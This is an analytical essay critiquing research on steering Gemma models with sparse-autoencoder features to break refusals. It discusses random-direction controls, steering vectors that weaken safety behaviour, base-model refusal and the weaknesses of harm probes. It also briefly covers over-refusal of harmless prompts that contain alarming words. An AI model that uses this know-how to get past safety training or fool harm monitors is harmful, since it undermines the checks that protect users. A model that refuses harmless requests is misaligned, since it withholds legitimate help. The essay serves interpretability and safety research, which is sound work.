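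Yorke's figures measure only how much the judge varied, since the answers stayed fixed. Generating new answers adds more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds and reports that 5–12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance even when the models always chose the most likely token, and 12–24% switched at a common setting for random sampling. Das and colleagues used a Neuronpedia tool whose *Steering* page shows that users can set the randomness and fix the seed, but their paper mentions only "default decoding".

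Judges may also make more mistakes on steered text than on ordinary text, because steering can distort it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 of 6,642 responses to jailbreak attacks that it had marked as harmful. Attacks that generate many candidates per prompt benefit most from such errors, because one false alarm is enough for a success. Any count of prompts that were vulnerable in at least one layer has the same problem, because each prompt is steered in up to 26 layers. For example, if 5% of a prompt's unsteered responses would receive a 5, then 26 independent attempts without steering would have a 74% chance of producing at least one.

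Better judges are hard to build. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the combination of judges that had the best balance of errors among those tested, and it still wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. Grok's error rate on steered responses is unknown because Das and colleagues had no independent labels to check its judgments against.

Noise probably doesn't explain all the rises, though. If noise alone caused them, as in the example above, they would be equally likely at every layer. Their concentration in layers 14 to 25 suggests that steering there has a real effect, unless those layers were tested more often. The rate of rises in the least responsive early layers could serve as a rough estimate of the noise.

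### Random features on the same prompts

Amplifying the same features raised scores much less often on the harmless rewrites. From this, Das and colleagues conclude that the features are mostly specific to the harmful prompt, and that the result differs from a generic disturbance of the model, which amplifying other features might also cause.

But harmless prompts offer less opportunity for a harmful answer. A disturbance that merely made the model more likely to answer questions could raise the score from 1 to 4 on the question about getting into a neighbour's house unnoticed. On a rewrite about securing one's own house, the same disturbance would produce a good answer with a score of 1. Scores would therefore rise less often on harmless prompts even if the experimenter had picked the features at random.

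| Features amplified | Harmful prompts | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the method | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Random, equally strong | not tested | not tested |

The most informative missing number is the result of amplifying random features on the harmful prompts. A result close to 17.4% would mean that selecting the features achieved nothing, while one close to 6% would mean that the selection matters a great deal. Applying the features from one harmful prompt to another would also test whether features are specific to a prompt.

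Random steering alone can have a substantial effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding random directions to the internal vectors of other, safety-trained models raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance averaged 4.6% with random directions and 4.6% with SAE features, and the features that raised it most had labels unrelated to harm.

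The equal averages slightly understate the effect of the SAE features, because the two tests used different layers. In the same layer and on a single prompt, SAE features did 1–4 percentage points better than random directions. The nearest equivalent in the Gemma experiment is the 4.8% of responses that rose from 1 to 4 or 5. The models, judges and steering strengths all differ, so the similarity to 4.6% isn't evidence that Gemma would respond to random features in the same way. It does mean that an effect of this size needs a control. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions had much less effect in late layers, where many of the rises in Gemma-2-2B occurred.

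Other results also suggest that random steering can change a model's behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), amplifying a random SAE feature reduced refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, while amplifying a feature chosen for refusal increased them. Fewer refusals may not mean more harmful answers, since a badly disturbed model may write nonsense. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random directions pushed some models noticeably towards English, although directions chosen for language worked better. It recommends judging an effect against the model's general sensitivity to disturbance.

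A good control must also match the strength of the original intervention. Three perpendicular directions, each amplified by 10, add up to a change of length $10\sqrt{3}\approx 17.3$, while three that nearly coincide add up to almost 30, so amplifying each member of a random trio by 10 would not guarantee an equally strong intervention. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) makes a similar point about SAE-based safety controls and compares them with other steering methods at matched strength.

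Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran almost exactly this control for a different behaviour. They suppressed three features in a small Qwen model that concerned philosophy of mind, statements about being an AI, and wonder. In 7 of 72 responses, suppressing all three turned the answer to an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe, into a template full of meaningless codes. They repeated the experiment with five trios of unrelated features, matched for the angles between them and the length of their sum, and saw the same failure in none of 360 responses.

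Amplifying the unrelated trios still made between 8% and 54% of responses break down in more ordinary ways, such as repetition, compared with 4% for the chosen trio. The choice of features mattered for one kind of failure but not for damage in general. Scoring only overall quality might have hidden the difference or reversed it.

Their results on Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model in the harm experiment, are more encouraging for feature selection. Amplifying three chosen features caused 58.3% of responses to ordinary requests to break down, against 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also finds a clear difference, using steering vectors computed from contrasting examples. These vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while three kinds of control stayed near zero: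 random directions of equal length, the same examples with shuffled labels, and a control matched for disruption of unrelated responses. Chosen directions can therefore have much larger effects than random ones, but it is still unknown whether they do so for harmful output in Gemma-2-2B.

### Equal results from one token and from many

The comparison between grouping rules can't replace a random control. Das and colleagues take the similar success of the cluster and single-token rules as evidence that one harmful token is enough to find the responsible features. The results fit that reading, but they also fit the possibility that the choice of features matters little, in which case any two selection rules would perform about equally well.

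The linkage rule raised scores on fewer prompts than the other rules did. Das and colleagues believe its size limit is the reason. If so, the rule may succeed just as often as the others when it finds a group. Success rates per test, reported separately for each rule, would show whether it does.

It would also help to know how often the rules select the same features. If the cluster and single-token rules usually select the same three, their equal success is almost guaranteed, and the overlap supports the claim that a single token can reproduce the larger search. If they usually select different features that work equally well, it is harder to claim that either rule has located *the* responsible group.

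Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, provide some evidence from Gemma-2-2B that exact rankings are a poor guide to which features steer best. They ranked SAE features by how well each distinguished desired from undesired text, on tasks that included reducing toxicity. In 32 trials, they kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these partly random sets steered the model better than the top 100. This suggests that several different sets can steer a model about equally well, but not that arbitrary features would work, since all the candidates ranked fairly high among thousands of features.

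### Steering that weakens refusal

Features with no obvious link to harm could raise harm scores by making the model less likely to refuse. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this with steering vectors for traits other than refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness.

In six models, steering with these vectors changed the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers. The changes were usually below 15 percentage points for plain requests but much larger for jailbreak prompts, ranging from an increase of 57 points to a decrease of 50. A trait's name did not reliably predict whether steering would make a model more or less safe. Steering tended to make a model less safe when the vector pointed against its refusal direction and safer when the vector pointed along it.

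For one kind of jailbreak, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between steering vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The published statistics imply that each model's percentage is based on only about nine vectors.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues then removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. This typically shrank the average change in unsafe answers by only 15–25%, so that part did not cause the whole effect. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a change in refusal.

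Removing a steering vector's component along the refusal direction can leave most of the vector's length intact. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3 to the refusal direction pushes the model 3 units against refusal. Removing that component leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{100-9}\approx 9.5$, so the disturbance is almost as large as before. If the size of the disturbance alone causes some of the damage, most of that damage will remain.

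Amplifying a feature can also lead to a harmful answer when the feature barely overlaps with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B with the 30 SAE features that most often broke the model's refusals. The average cosine was 0.027, too small to conclude that the features work simply by opposing refusal.

Either route would change the interpretation of the Gemma results. If amplifying features for weather, OpenGL and scales together made the model less likely to refuse, the harm score would rise even if the group did not contain the model's representation of financial crime or its instructions for committing one. Das and colleagues could check this by computing the cosine between each group's summed direction and a refusal direction, then comparing the groups that raised the score with those that didn't. They could also remove the overlap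 with the refusal direction and repeat the steering.

### What refusal means in a base model

Das and colleagues describe amplification as moving the model "from refusal to compliance", but the 2B model they steered was almost certainly the base model, which has not had a chat model's safety training. Neuronpedia lists the relevant SAEs under plain Gemma-2-2B and marks them as trained on the pretrained model. Its page for the instruction-tuned model has only the AxBench directions. Liu and colleagues also classify Gemma-2-2B as a base model.

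Base models can refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models, including the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on 100 harmful requests. On average, the models refused 48% of these requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. Ablating a refusal direction in the Gemma base model almost eliminated its refusals, so the model appears to use an internal mechanism similar to its chat version's.

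Whether a base model refuses depends heavily on how the prompt frames the text. The researchers presented each request to the three models as part of a conversation with an assistant, where a refusal is a plausible continuation. When they used Gemma's standard chat format instead, the base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense. They caution that small changes to a prompt can alter refusal rates considerably. Chatbot conversations in the training data may have taught recent models to refuse, although a Llama model trained before ChatGPT's release also refused about half of the harmful requests.

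These results show that Gemma-2-2B could have refused some prompts in the steering experiment, but not how often it did. An unsteered response could score 1 because the model declined, repeated the question or changed the subject. Given the question about the neighbour's house, a base model might continue with a list of similar questions. Amplifying a feature for how-to questions could then prompt an answer and raise the score to 4, even though the model had never refused. Sorting the unsteered responses that scored 1 into refusals and other safe text would show how often steering overcame a refusal.

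The paper's smaller experiment on Gemma-2-9B-IT is more relevant to safety training because the model is instruction-tuned. Das and colleagues found features in the 9B base model and amplified them in the instruction-tuned version, in layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. The effects were weak, and the highest count under the cluster rule was two prompts, in layer 20. The linkage rule had little or no effect on harmful prompts but raised scores on up to three harmless ones, the reverse of the main pattern in the smaller model.

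Amplifying the features had more effect at layers 9 and 20 than at layer 31, although layer 31 is about three quarters of the way through the model and corresponds to the range that worked best in Gemma-2-2B. The experiments differed in several ways, including the model's size, its training and how well the SAEs matched the steered model, so it is hard to say which difference weakened the effect. With counts of two or three prompts, the stronger effect at earlier layers could also be noise.

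## Whether features respond to the word or the meaning

To find out whether a feature responds to a harmful word or a harmful meaning, an experimenter has to keep the alarming word while changing the purpose of the request, then keep the purpose while changing the words.

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I kill a person? | How can I get into my neighbour's house unnoticed while they are away? |
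| Harmless | How can I kill a Python process? | How can I close a program that has frozen? |

A feature that responds to alarming words should be active in the left-hand column, and one that responds to harm should be active in the top row. The experimenter has to measure the feature's activation near the end of each question, because the model's vectors at "kill" are the same in both questions.

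### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough test of this kind on SAE features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, though for reasoning rather than harm. They studied features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. A feature that only detects "wait" would fit that description, because step-by-step solutions often use phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", yet researchers often take such features to represent reasoning.

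They took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$,

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and they kept the top 100. For each of these features, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning passages and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Some versions put three tokens at the start, scattered them, or substituted them for existing words. Others inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

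They then recomputed $d$ between 500 edited and 500 unedited passages and classified each feature by its largest effect from any of eight insertion methods. The table shows how many of the 100 features fell into each class. The main results cover 14 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset. The last column gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the two datasets.

| Class | Effect of insertion | Main configurations | Gemma-2-2B |
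|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d\ge 0.8$ | 23–66 | 2 and 1 |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5\le d<0.8$ | 6–16 | 18 and 7 |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2\le d<0.5$ | 14–25 | 36 and 35 |
| Context-dependent | $d<0.2$, or not significant | 10–55 | 44 and 57 |

In the main configurations, 45–90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens to some degree. Even responses in the weak class are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 passages on each side, an effect of 0.2 is about three standard errors.

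Das and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B. Ma and colleagues studied the same model with an SAE of the same size from the same collection, but only at layer 13. About half of the SAE's features responded to the tokens, but hardly any responded strongly. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence that the features in the harm experiment are mostly word detectors.

The test also has limits. The comparison passages are unedited, so part of the effect could come from inserting *any* out-of-place tokens. In one configuration, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, which the paper describes as parity with the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. Finally, a feature that responds to "wait" might also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain the word.

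### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues examined 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations. For each one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what pattern the feature detects. It also wrote two kinds of counterexample, text without reasoning that activates the feature to at least half its maximum and paraphrases that keep the reasoning but reduce the activation to under a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and usually needed one or two rounds.

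None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to ways of opening an explanation, such as "We are given". However, a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail the test too. Unless a feature with an agreed meaning passes the same test, we can't tell whether these features fail to track reasoning or whether the test is too strict for any feature to pass.

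The paper also offers a reason why SAEs might favour words. Imagine that every reasoning passage contributes one unit along a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and another unit spread randomly over 100 other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. In an idealised SAE, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ turns each coordinate $x$ into

$$\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda/2,\;0).$$

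With $\lambda=0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them become zero. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the other coordinates' squared length.

Something similar could happen with harm, because "bomb" is a fixed cue while harmful requests take many forms. However, this argument holds only if harm has no fixed direction. If it does have one, as research on the harmfulness signal suggests, an SAE could retain that direction as easily as a word's.

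### The same test for harm features

This test would be fairly simple to run on harm features. An experimenter could take the features that Das and colleagues amplified, find the tokens that activate each one most strongly in harmful prompts, and insert those tokens into harmless passages. Inserting neutral tokens into copies of the same passages would control for the disruption caused by inserting a token. If a feature selected from the burglary question became active when "unnoticed" appeared in an article about birdwatching, the word alone would be enough to activate it.

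Adding a word to unrelated text is a harder test to interpret for harmful words than for words like "wait". Adding "wait" to an encyclopedia article doesn't turn the article into reasoning, but adding "bomb" does make it mention a bomb, and a feature for mentions of weapons *should* respond to that. A better test would use words in harmless senses, such as "bath bomb", and measure the feature's activation a few tokens later, once the context has made the meaning clear. The experimenter could also rewrite harmful requests without any of the activating tokens and check whether the feature stays active. A human reader could confirm that each rewritten request still asks for the same thing.

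An easier first step would be the census in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), in which a language model examines ten strong activations of each feature. A feature passes if one coherent concept best explains at least six of them and no rule about surface form, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, is sufficient. This would catch simple word detectors. It wouldn't show whether a feature fails to activate on harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, because it uses only text on which the feature is already active.

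### Crossing harm with alarming words

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran a two-by-two experiment like the one at the start of this section on a small Qwen chat model, with 120 prompts per cell. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and Kwon sorted them by whether they contain words from a fixed list of alarming terms. The harmless prompts with alarming words come from XSTest, and the ordinary ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Kwon used a probe to compute a harm score between 0 and 1 from the model's vector at the last token of each prompt.

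| Prompts | Source | Refusal rate | Mean probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 1.00 | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 1.00 | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 0.59 | 0.225 |
| Harmless, ordinary words | Alpaca | 0.08 | 0.035 |

Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that wording has a smaller effect, which appears as over-refusal. In harmful requests, alarming words made no difference to refusal and almost none to the probe's output.

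Alarming words can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2, a model that refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. With 120 prompts per cell, a gap of seven points is about one standard error, so the experiment can't show whether alarming words have a small effect.

The evidence that *harm* makes the difference is weaker than it looks in the table. Comparing the two AdvBench cells shows only that the listed words matter little. Measuring the effect of harm requires comparing AdvBench with XSTest or Alpaca, which also differ from it in style. The probe was trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, so it could give both AdvBench cells a score of 0.98 by recognising how AdvBench prompts are written. XSTest is the only source in the table that was not in the probe's training data.

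The model refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts, although their average probe score was low. Alarming words seem to affect the model's refusals more than they affect the probe, though Kwon acknowledges that differences between the datasets may account for part of this result.

### Why probes disagree about alarming words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about probes. Their probes, which also read the last token, wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. They conclude that probes learn alarming words and patterns of phrasing instead of harmfulness.

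Their other experiments suggest that the probes respond more to phrasing than to particular words. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while preserving the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. If the probes had relied mainly on words like "bomb", most of these false positives should have disappeared.

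When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes respond to phrasing. But in a separate test, their probes also classified most *harmful* prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, and the best probe detected only 43% of AdvBench. The probes may therefore have classified the rephrased prompts as harmless only because they no longer resembled the training data. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect them.

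Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement with Kwon. Kwon's probe raised false alarms on only 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it also gave XSTest's harmful prompts an average score of just 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench. Its false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because it tends to give prompts written in the XSTest style low scores, whether or not they are harmful. When Kwon added other sources of harmful prompts to the training data, the probe detected more harmful prompts, but its false-alarm rate rose to 64%, well within the range Wang and colleagues report.

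The choice of test set can matter even more. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts. He then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might be for help analysing a malicious program during a security incident, and the other for help adapting the program for an attack.

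| Probe | Training data | Harmless test prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest | 12% |
| Kwon | Mixed harmful sources | XSTest | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | Not specified for this test | XSTest | 40–80% |
| Schwarz | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest | 0–1.2% |
| Schwarz | AdvBench and Alpaca | Legitimate requests from the pairs | 69–99% |

The last two rows are for the same probes at the same thresholds. A probe can leave a software question containing the word "kill" unflagged and still flag nearly every legitimate question about malware. XSTest mostly tests whether a probe wrongly flags a word used in an unrelated sense, while the pairs test whether it can distinguish two purposes within a dangerous topic.

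The probes did retain some information about purpose, since they scored the harmful request higher in 83–93% of pairs. But ordering the requests correctly within each pair isn't enough to set a usable threshold. For example, the harmful and harmless requests might score 9 and 8 in one pair, and 6 and 5 in another. The order is right in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 6 also blocks the harmless one that scored 8.

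The type of probe also matters, but changing it mostly trades false alarms for missed harmful requests. Schwarz's main probes use the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors, which is also a common way to compute a concept direction. Three other classifiers trained on the same data flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found that changing the layer or classifier didn't fix their probes.

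Training on the matched pairs themselves worked much better. The resulting classifiers ranked a random harmful request above a random legitimate one 98–99.5% of the time, so the model's vectors contain information that separates the requests. However, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 95.5% after training on the same pairs. Wording alone is enough to separate most of the requests, so the higher scores aren't strong evidence that the vectors represent purpose separately from words.

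All these experiments are about probes, not SAE features, but they are relevant to the search for concept-aligned tokens, which also starts with a direction and a threshold. A direction for "malware" that aligns with tokens in a harmful request may align just as well with tokens in a security analyst's question.

### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

The opposite test is whether a feature stays active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model replace one word at a time with a synonym. They added a short prompt for the sentence's topic and compared which SAE features were active at the end of the original and reworded texts. On average, only about 70% of the features were shared, with 73% for Gemma-2-2B and a 16,384-feature SAE.

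The strongest features were more stable, and none of the five most active features that Li and colleagues tracked switched off when a synonym replaced the original word. This is mildly reassuring for a method that starts from the most active features at a token, although a feature can stay on and still drop in rank. The groups built around those features are more likely to change with the wording, because they may include weaker features that switch on or off.

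When Li and colleagues chose the replacement token to disturb the SAE, the overlap fell to around 20–30%, and they could switch off most of the strong features. But a probe on the model's own vectors still detected the original topic or sentiment almost as often as before. The model can retain information about a text while the text's active SAE features change considerably, which is a reason not to treat a list of those features as a stable summary of meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a similar mismatch between how much a text's meaning changes and how much its active features change.

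But a 30% change is hard to interpret without a comparison. If replacing a word with an *unrelated* one changed 80% of the features, the SAE would be tracking meaning fairly well. If it also changed 30%, the features would be responding to the replacement itself.

Some features clearly follow meaning across very different inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a feature that is active on security vulnerabilities in computer code and on images of people bypassing security measures. Another is active on discussions of software backdoors and on images of hidden cameras. Some of the images, such as advertisements for software that records keystrokes, may contain relevant text, but word detection couldn't easily explain the response to an image of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These examples were selected from SAEs with millions of features, so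 they don't show that such features are common.

There is also evidence that a word can lead to features for its meaning. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on text that discussed animals without naming their class. It then compared the 32 strongest features for a class name with the 32 features most often active on members of that class. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. If the same holds for "burglary", starting from that word would lead to features that are also active on descriptions of burglaries. But some of the shared features may respond to any animal, and comparing "fish" with reptiles would show how many. The overlap may also be smaller for burglary, because a polite question about a neighbour's house is less closely tied to that word than a salmon is to "fish".

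### Which token-based findings have faced these tests

Das and colleagues ran neither test on their features. Their harmless rewrites come closest, but these change the words and the meaning together, and the experiment scores the model's responses instead of measuring whether the features are active. Their results would look the same if the selected features responded to "unnoticed" wherever it occurred. A single token could still be enough to find useful features in that case, but "harm-responsible" would be the wrong description of them.

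Prosvirnin and colleagues claim that JADR's signal tracks the meaning of danger. They have run half of the test for this, because their harmless controls contain alarming words. To support the claim, they would also need to separate the dangerous prompts by wording and check that those without alarming words score as high as the rest.

The CC-Delta selection already excludes features that respond only to a word in the request. But it compares two equally harmful versions of a request, so it can't show that the remaining features represent harm.

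Shah and colleagues' probes did badly on an informal version of the test, giving high scores to harmless words such as "the". The question is still open for the feature groups in Gemma-2-2B, and the weak token effects that Ma and colleagues found in that model are a reason not to guess the answer.

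## Whether a feature that detects harmful words also produces harmful text

An SAE feature's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream. Das and colleagues choose features by their activations at prompt tokens, which depend on the encoder, then test them by amplifying them, which depends almost entirely on the decoder. Two features with the same decoder vector and unrelated encoders would have the same effect if their activations were set by hand to the same strength. The method therefore relies on a connection between the text that activates a feature and the text that the feature helps to produce.

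### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured this connection in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs of the same size and from the same collection as those in the harm experiment. For each feature, they apply the logit lens to the decoder vector and keep the 20 tokens it promotes most, a list they call $\ell$. They also take 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token where its activation peaks in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that appear on the list:

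$$S_{\mathrm{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the token on the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\mathrm{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

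Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma. The rank hardly matters, since even the probability of the 1,000th-ranked token is multiplied by 0.996. The output score is close to how much steering increases the probability that the next word is one of those the feature promotes most.

A feature in layer 8 has a high input score, 0.82, because its activation usually peaks at "primary" and its decoder vector promotes various spellings of that word. Its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified the feature on the opening "She saw a", a medium strength produced a sentence about a teacher, which they count as no effect. At high strength, the model repeatedly wrote "school". Later layers apparently responded to the added vector as if "primary" had just appeared, and predicted the word that often follows it.

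A feature in layer 22 has the opposite profile. Its decoder vector promotes "hair", its output score is 0.81, and its input score is 0. At a suitable strength, the model continued the same opening with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. The input score of 0 means the feature's activation never peaked at "hair" or any other word on its list. It presumably peaks just before, where "hair" is a likely next word.

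A search that starts from the token "hair" would tend to miss the feature that makes the model write "hair", because that feature should be active one token earlier. Likewise, in "How can I kill a person?", a feature that promotes "kill" should be active at "I". The features active at "kill" mostly register that the word has appeared or help to predict what comes next.

Arad and colleagues tested 100 random features from each layer and found that few scored high on both measures. Those few seldom produce the word that activates them. One in layer 18 responds to "contact" and makes the model write "lenses", and one in layer 3 responds to "have" and makes it write "been". A similar feature for "bomb" might lead the model to write "threat" or "shelter".

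### What the scores leave out

The input score counts only activating tokens that the feature also promotes, so a good detector can have a low score. For example, if a feature responded to every mention of a bomb and promoted "police", its input score would be zero.

The input score also depends on Gemma's use of the same vectors to represent tokens at its input and to score them at its output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) helps explain this by comparing each feature's encoder with a model's input vectors and its decoder with the output vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output vectors, many early features match coherent groups of words on the encoder side only, while over half of the features in the final layer do so on the decoder side.

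Gemma uses the same vectors to represent incoming words and to score outgoing ones, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features tend to be similar. Both comparisons therefore give the same U-shape, with many matches in the first and last layers and fewer in between. The shared word vectors may be largely why the layer-8 feature's decoder vector matches "primary". An early Llama feature could detect "primary" just as well and still have an input score near zero.

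In Gemma-2-2B, only about 24% of features promote a coherent group of words by Liu and Deng's criteria. Others affect which positions the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng removed features they expected to direct attention this way, and compared the effect with that of removing another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the chosen features changed the relevant attention far more, with a median ratio of at least 9 in every set of tests.

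A feature could affect a harmful answer by changing attention. For example, it could make later positions attend less to the part of a prompt that reveals the prompt's purpose. Such a feature might have low input and output scores, because neither score measures attention.

### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues propose choosing features for steering by their output score. They count how many words from a feature's list appear in each steered text. This count averaged 0.5–0.6 without filtering and 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9.

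This test is partly circular because the output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes words on its list more likely, and the test then counts words from the same list. Layer depth also explains a good part of the gain, since the count was about 0.8 for all features in the later layers before filtering by output score.

AxBench is a more independent test because another model judges whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

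| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE result that AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's main reported improvement, two to three times, comes from comparing its filtered results with AxBench's original ones. But its own unfiltered results were already much better than the originals, perhaps because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering multiplied the paper's own unfiltered score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The output score is still useful, but only part of the reported improvement can be credited to it.

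Liu and colleagues also found that ranking features by activation statistics misses some useful ones whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of top-ranked features. Adding these features to the selection raised the success rate of detoxifying Gemma-2-2B from 71.3% to 75.5% with one ranking method, but made almost no difference with another.

### Late layers and the harm experiment

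Das and colleagues select features by the input that activates them and never measure what output those features promote. A feature that is strongly active at an aligned token can enter a group whether or not it affects the output.

This probably selects different kinds of features at different layers. Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the model tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, from about layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, the pattern reverses. Features in between tend to have low scores on both. In the question about getting into a neighbour's house, the early features active at "unnoticed" probably represent that word, while many of the late ones should promote likely next words, such as "by" or "while".

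The rises in harm scores between layers 14 and 25 may have another explanation. Features in late layers affect the model's words most directly, whatever those features represent. Amplifying features for cookery might produce similar rises in cookery scores in the same layers. If so, the pattern would show where amplification changes the output most easily, rather than where the model represents harm.

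The explanation doesn't fit all the results, since the rises begin around layer 14, where output scores are still low. In the larger instruction-tuned model, Das and colleagues found a smaller effect at layer 31 than at layers 9 and 20, although output scores in Gemma-2-9B also increase with depth. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions were less effective at breaking refusals in late layers. Making a model write "hair" and making it comply with a request are different effects, and compliance may depend on earlier processing. Running the missing random-feature control at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

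Output scores for the harm features would also take little compute, since each requires only one run of the model on a short prompt. Even three new features for each of the 10,306 tests would require only about 31,000 runs. The words each feature promotes would be as informative as its score. If the weather feature in the financial-crime group has a high output score, amplifying it should make the model write about weather, which hardly explains why an answer about fraud would become more harmful. If its score is low, the group must have worked through its other features or less directly, such as by weakening refusal.

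### Neurons that write toxic words

Research on toxic language provides a stricter test because it starts with components chosen for their output. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an older model with no safety training. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction. The best-matching vectors promoted swear words, sexual terms and insults such as "delusional" and "hypocritical".

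Subtracting a multiple of one such vector from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop doesn't measure how much the vector's neuron had contributed to the toxicity, because the subtraction pushes the model away from toxic words no matter which components were promoting them.

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely, without letting the model drift far from its original behaviour. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the weights barely changed. The toxic neurons' output vectors were still there, but the neurons were less active because small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO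 had taught the model to bypass these neurons without removing its ability to write toxic text.

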